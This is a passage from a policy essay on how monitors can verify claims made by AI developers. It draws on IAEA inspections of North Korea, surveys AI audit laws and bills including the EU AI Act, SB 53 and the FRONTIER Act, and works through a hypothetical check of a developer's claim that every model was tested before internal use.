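For example, ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 correspond to batches separated about 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9 years ago. An equal mixture of the youngest and oldest would look like one batch separated two years ago, so the agency needed samples from different parts of the plant. The real samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

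The plutonium and the waste also didn't match. North Korea said both came from the same operation, but they contained different proportions of plutonium isotopes. North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared, but the samples could not show whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

More waste might have answered that question. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites near the plant that looked like waste stores. They also showed signs that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. North Korea called them military sites and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, using a power it already had but had hardly ever used. Its governing board looked at the American images and backed the request. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the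 board found it in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council.

The images came from North Korea's main adversary, so they would have been weak evidence on their own. The samples gave the agency a reason, independent of American intelligence, to ask for access. Even with both kinds of evidence, the agency didn't gain access to the two sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty that June, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

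### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any place on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also take samples at other locations to resolve a question about the declaration.

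More than 140 countries have an Additional Protocol in force, but North Korea doesn't. The protocol's main benefit is that inspectors can routinely ask about undeclared activity, before a disagreement becomes a crisis. It doesn't let them search a whole country at will.

### Where the comparison with companies fails

Nuclear inspection is a good model for the order in which monitors should work. Inspectors first get a declaration, then test it against evidence they collected themselves, and use any mismatch to justify asking for more.

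Models leave less evidence behind than plutonium does, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and delete the copy later, leaving perhaps only a log to show that it existed. The IAEA also has a figure for how small a diversion it needs to detect. It uses 8 kg of plutonium as the rough amount from which someone might make a bomb, but nobody has agreed on a similar figure for an unsafe model.

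In other ways, companies are easier to check than countries. A court can order a company to hand over records and punish it for refusing, but no court could do that to North Korea. However, governments fund the IAEA, while many AI assessors need the developer's money, or at least its permission to enter.

### Who can demand what from AI developers

The table covers the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026. A dash means the table's sources don't give that term.

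| Measure | Status and start | Access | Who picks the auditor | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Documents and the model itself, including source code | The Commission, which can appoint outside experts | A summary of training data; most of what the Commission obtains stays confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
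| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | No audit required | Safety framework; reports on new models | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect January 2027 | Safety disclosures; incident reports | No annual audit required | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance with safeguards | – | – | – |
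| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | What a verifier needs to certify a model | Developer, from verifiers the state approves | – | None for staying out |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | None; it regulates auditors | Developer | Register of auditors | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill introduced in July 2026 | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Developer; the largest must also hire a licensed verifier | Summaries and redacted reports | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
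| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | External auditor and internal controls | – | – | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company that withholds documents or access to the model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that only the developer's own staff use may fall outside it.

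California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mostly on what developers report. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes that SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and that New York is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits.

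The California bills SB 813 and AB 1405 may not have become law. As introduced, SB 813 would let developers volunteer for certification by a state-approved private body and gain some legal protection in return. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. The state's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so either bill would have to be reintroduced if it had not become law by then.

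The White House accord commits six companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue to enforce it, but if a company claims to comply, monitors can test that claim.

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties as companies grow. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, estimates that roughly five companies are "very large."

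Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The very large ones would also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough, since a company could follow a weak framework perfectly. The verifier would have to cover internal use as well as released models.

The developer picks and pays both the yearly auditor and the licensed verifier, but it can't make the yearly auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The yearly auditor sends its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The licensed verifier sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Simultaneous delivery makes it harder for the developer to delay or soften bad news, although it could still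 argue over a draft.

The government could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. These assessments resemble the back-checks that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, but the bill sets no minimum rate for them. Verifiers would have little reason to worry if officials ordered only one every few years.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had warned about the failure and recommended a suitable fix. That rewards careful work, but it also rewards long lists of minor warnings that a verifier can point to later. The bill would also shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might attract more firms, but it removes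 one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful.

The standard is hard to audit. A model's protection is adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, similarly said at a conference that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

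Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. In a case like the delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal, the rule would therefore shorten only the part of the delay that came after OpenAI understood the problem. Members of the public could also file confidential reports.

The bill has no special protection for employees who speak up, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft that included such protection. The sponsors later split that draft into separate bills, so another bill could still provide it.

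### What changed in November

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it could have blocked Illinois's audits before the first one began.

On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, outlined a version that would preserve state laws that are stronger than the federal one. It would also let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards. The original bill let them restrict a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, and Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, had asked Congress to fill that gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without her Republican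 co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and that she wants audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

She had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new session begins on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits, though it hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. None of the three speakers at the conference Keith covered predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

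### Testing one claim with four monitors

Suppose a developer announces that "every model used internally passed our safety tests first". The monitors start by agreeing on what this means:

- "Model" covers every saved version that staff can use, because a small update can change how a model behaves.
- "Used" means that someone outside the testing team sent it a request. Running the tests doesn't count.
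- "Passed" means meeting a threshold set beforehand, with every attempt on record. If an unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 59% chance of passing at least one of four attempts.
- "First" means that the final result entered the log before the first staff request did.

The monitors then divide the work. The embedded assessor gets the developer's register of versions, the test results and the request logs. Employees tell a monitor which versions they used, when, and whether anyone got early access. The cloud host reports when the developer's machines started and stopped serving models. The regulator provides the developer's official filings and any confidential reports, and can demand missing records if the law allows.

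Anyone can type an earlier date into a report, so dates need to be checked. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. A developer could send the regulator a hash of each day's logs that evening. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a different string. If someone alters March's logs in June, the logs will no longer match the hashes sent in March. A hash can't show that a log was true when it was written, so the cloud host's separate records are still useful.

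The assessor can hash the model files as well, to check that the version staff used is the one that passed.

Suppose the register lists 40 versions, each as having passed a safety test before its first use. The cloud host's records show 46 occasions when machines began serving a model, and 40 of them match the register. Of the other six, three were safety tests, one was a restart after a crash, and one was a demonstration of an older version that had already passed. The remaining start, which came shortly before the tests of a version the assessor calls M, is unexplained.

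| Date | Record | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March, 23:40 UTC | Machines start serving a model | Cloud host |
| 10 March | Message praising code written by "the new model" | Engineer |
| 12 March | M fails its safety test | Developer, seen by assessor |
| 14 March | M passes a second test | Developer, seen by assessor |
| 17 March | Register gives this as M's first internal use | Developer, seen by assessor |
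| 30 April | Filing states that all models passed before use | Regulator |

A one-day difference could come from time zones, but the nine days between the machines starting and the official first use need an explanation. The second test also needs one, because the developer may have fixed M or simply tried again.

The developer might say that its staff were preparing the machines for the tests. The assessor could check this against the request logs. If 30 people outside the testing team sent requests to M from 9 March, the developer's explanation is false, and staff kept using M after it failed. If the logs for that week are missing, the assessor should call the claim that staff kept using M unconfirmed, because the engineer may have meant another model. The missing logs would be a separate discrepancy.

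The developer should see the findings before publication, since it may know about a restart that nobody else does. But it shouldn't decide whether its own explanation is good enough. The assessor decides what the evidence shows, the regulator decides whether to act, and a court settles any dispute about the law. Nuclear inspections divide the work similarly. IAEA inspectors report facts, the agency's board judges compliance, and the UN Security Council decides on sanctions.

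The monitors would have trouble getting the cloud host's records. SB 53 doesn't give outside assessors a right to them, and the FRONTIER Act requires only developers to give verifiers access. The monitors would need the developer's consent, or help from an authority that can issue a subpoena. A developer that wants people to believe its claim could give that consent in advance.

### Sharing findings while keeping secrets

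The four monitors don't need to see all of each other's evidence. For example, the assessor can ask the host whether a particular account began serving a model before 14 March, and at what time, without telling the host the test results or seeing other customers' records.

Two monitors can compare hashes to check that they have the same document without showing it to each other. But hashing alone doesn't protect a short fact such as a date, because anyone who has the hash can calculate the hashes of all 365 dates in the year and find the match. Adding a long random number to the fact before hashing prevents this, provided the number stays secret.

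Some documents should stay on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying by its yearly auditor. The developer's restrictions on a licensed verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access. The public version of a verifier's report could leave out trade secrets but would have to describe the nature of each redaction. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it.

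Monitors also have to protect informants when they follow up a tip. If an engineer says a monitoring system was off on the night of 12 August, and only four people knew, a request for that night's log would lead the company to suspect those four. The assessor can instead ask for the logs of every monitoring system from June to September and find the gap as part of a routine check. This takes longer, so monitors should agree beforehand on when a danger is urgent enough to ask directly, and tell informants what they agreed before they talk.

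### The dangers of pooling evidence

Each additional monitor who knows a secret could leak it. If each of five monitors has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Monitors may also misuse their access. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Reports like that give anyone facing inspection a good reason to refuse. An AI developer might fear that an assessor will pass its methods to a rival or a government.

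Pooling can also make one mistake look like several confirmations. Before the 2003 invasion, reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger circulated among several governments. The IAEA examined letters that supposedly proved the deal and told the Security Council in March 2003 that they were forgeries. Each item in a shared file should therefore list its original source. Monitors should also write down their own findings before reading anyone else's, or the first confident report may shape the rest.

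When there are several monitors, each can easily assume that another has checked the difficult part. In the example, all four might assume that the register of 40 versions was complete. One of them, most naturally the assessor, has to be named as responsible for checking that. The FRONTIER Act has a sensible rule for subcontracting, under which a verifier that hands over part of its work would still be responsible for the whole report.

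Companies can influence the system before any audit begins. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to a reporter interviewed by Broadband Breakfast. Lawmakers had good reason to consult them because they know what is technically possible, but the companies also had an interest in duties they could easily meet. Monitors who work together for years may become as reluctant to embarrass each other as to embarrass the company.

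### Public or licensed private auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine American auditing systems. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the information was sensitive, checking was costly, the risks were uncertain, and failures could hurt outsiders. For example, public officials are heavily involved in certifying aircraft, while private bodies check radio devices under government supervision.

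On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company procedures, security and tests from outside the model. Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure how effective the audits were, so their comparison shows what governments do but not which arrangement works best.

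Licensed private auditors may be quicker to hire specialists and change their methods. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which government sets the standards, competing organisations check whether companies meet them, and companies choose whether to take part. Fathom has spent two years developing this model, so it has a stake in the model's success, though it takes no money from corporations. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest companies but keep the competing private verifiers.

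Competition among verifiers could lower standards when the company chooses its own verifier. Keith reports that Utah legislators are trying to prevent this problem as they consider mandatory audits. It would be especially severe with only five very large developers. If three verifiers shared that work and each developer paid the same fee, at least one verifier would have only one of the five as a client, and none would have all five. So no verifier could meet the usual 15% limit on one client's share of fees from this work alone.

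A public auditor doesn't depend on those fees, but it may lack skilled staff or political support. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of employees. A public body may also side with the company, as BaFin did with Wirecard.

Combining a public office with licensed verifiers is more promising than using either alone. The office could assign and pay the verifiers and recheck their work, as the researchers did with Gujarat's auditors, and leave the most sensitive tests to its own staff. Five developers with two main reports each per year would mean only ten reports, so the office could recheck part of every one.
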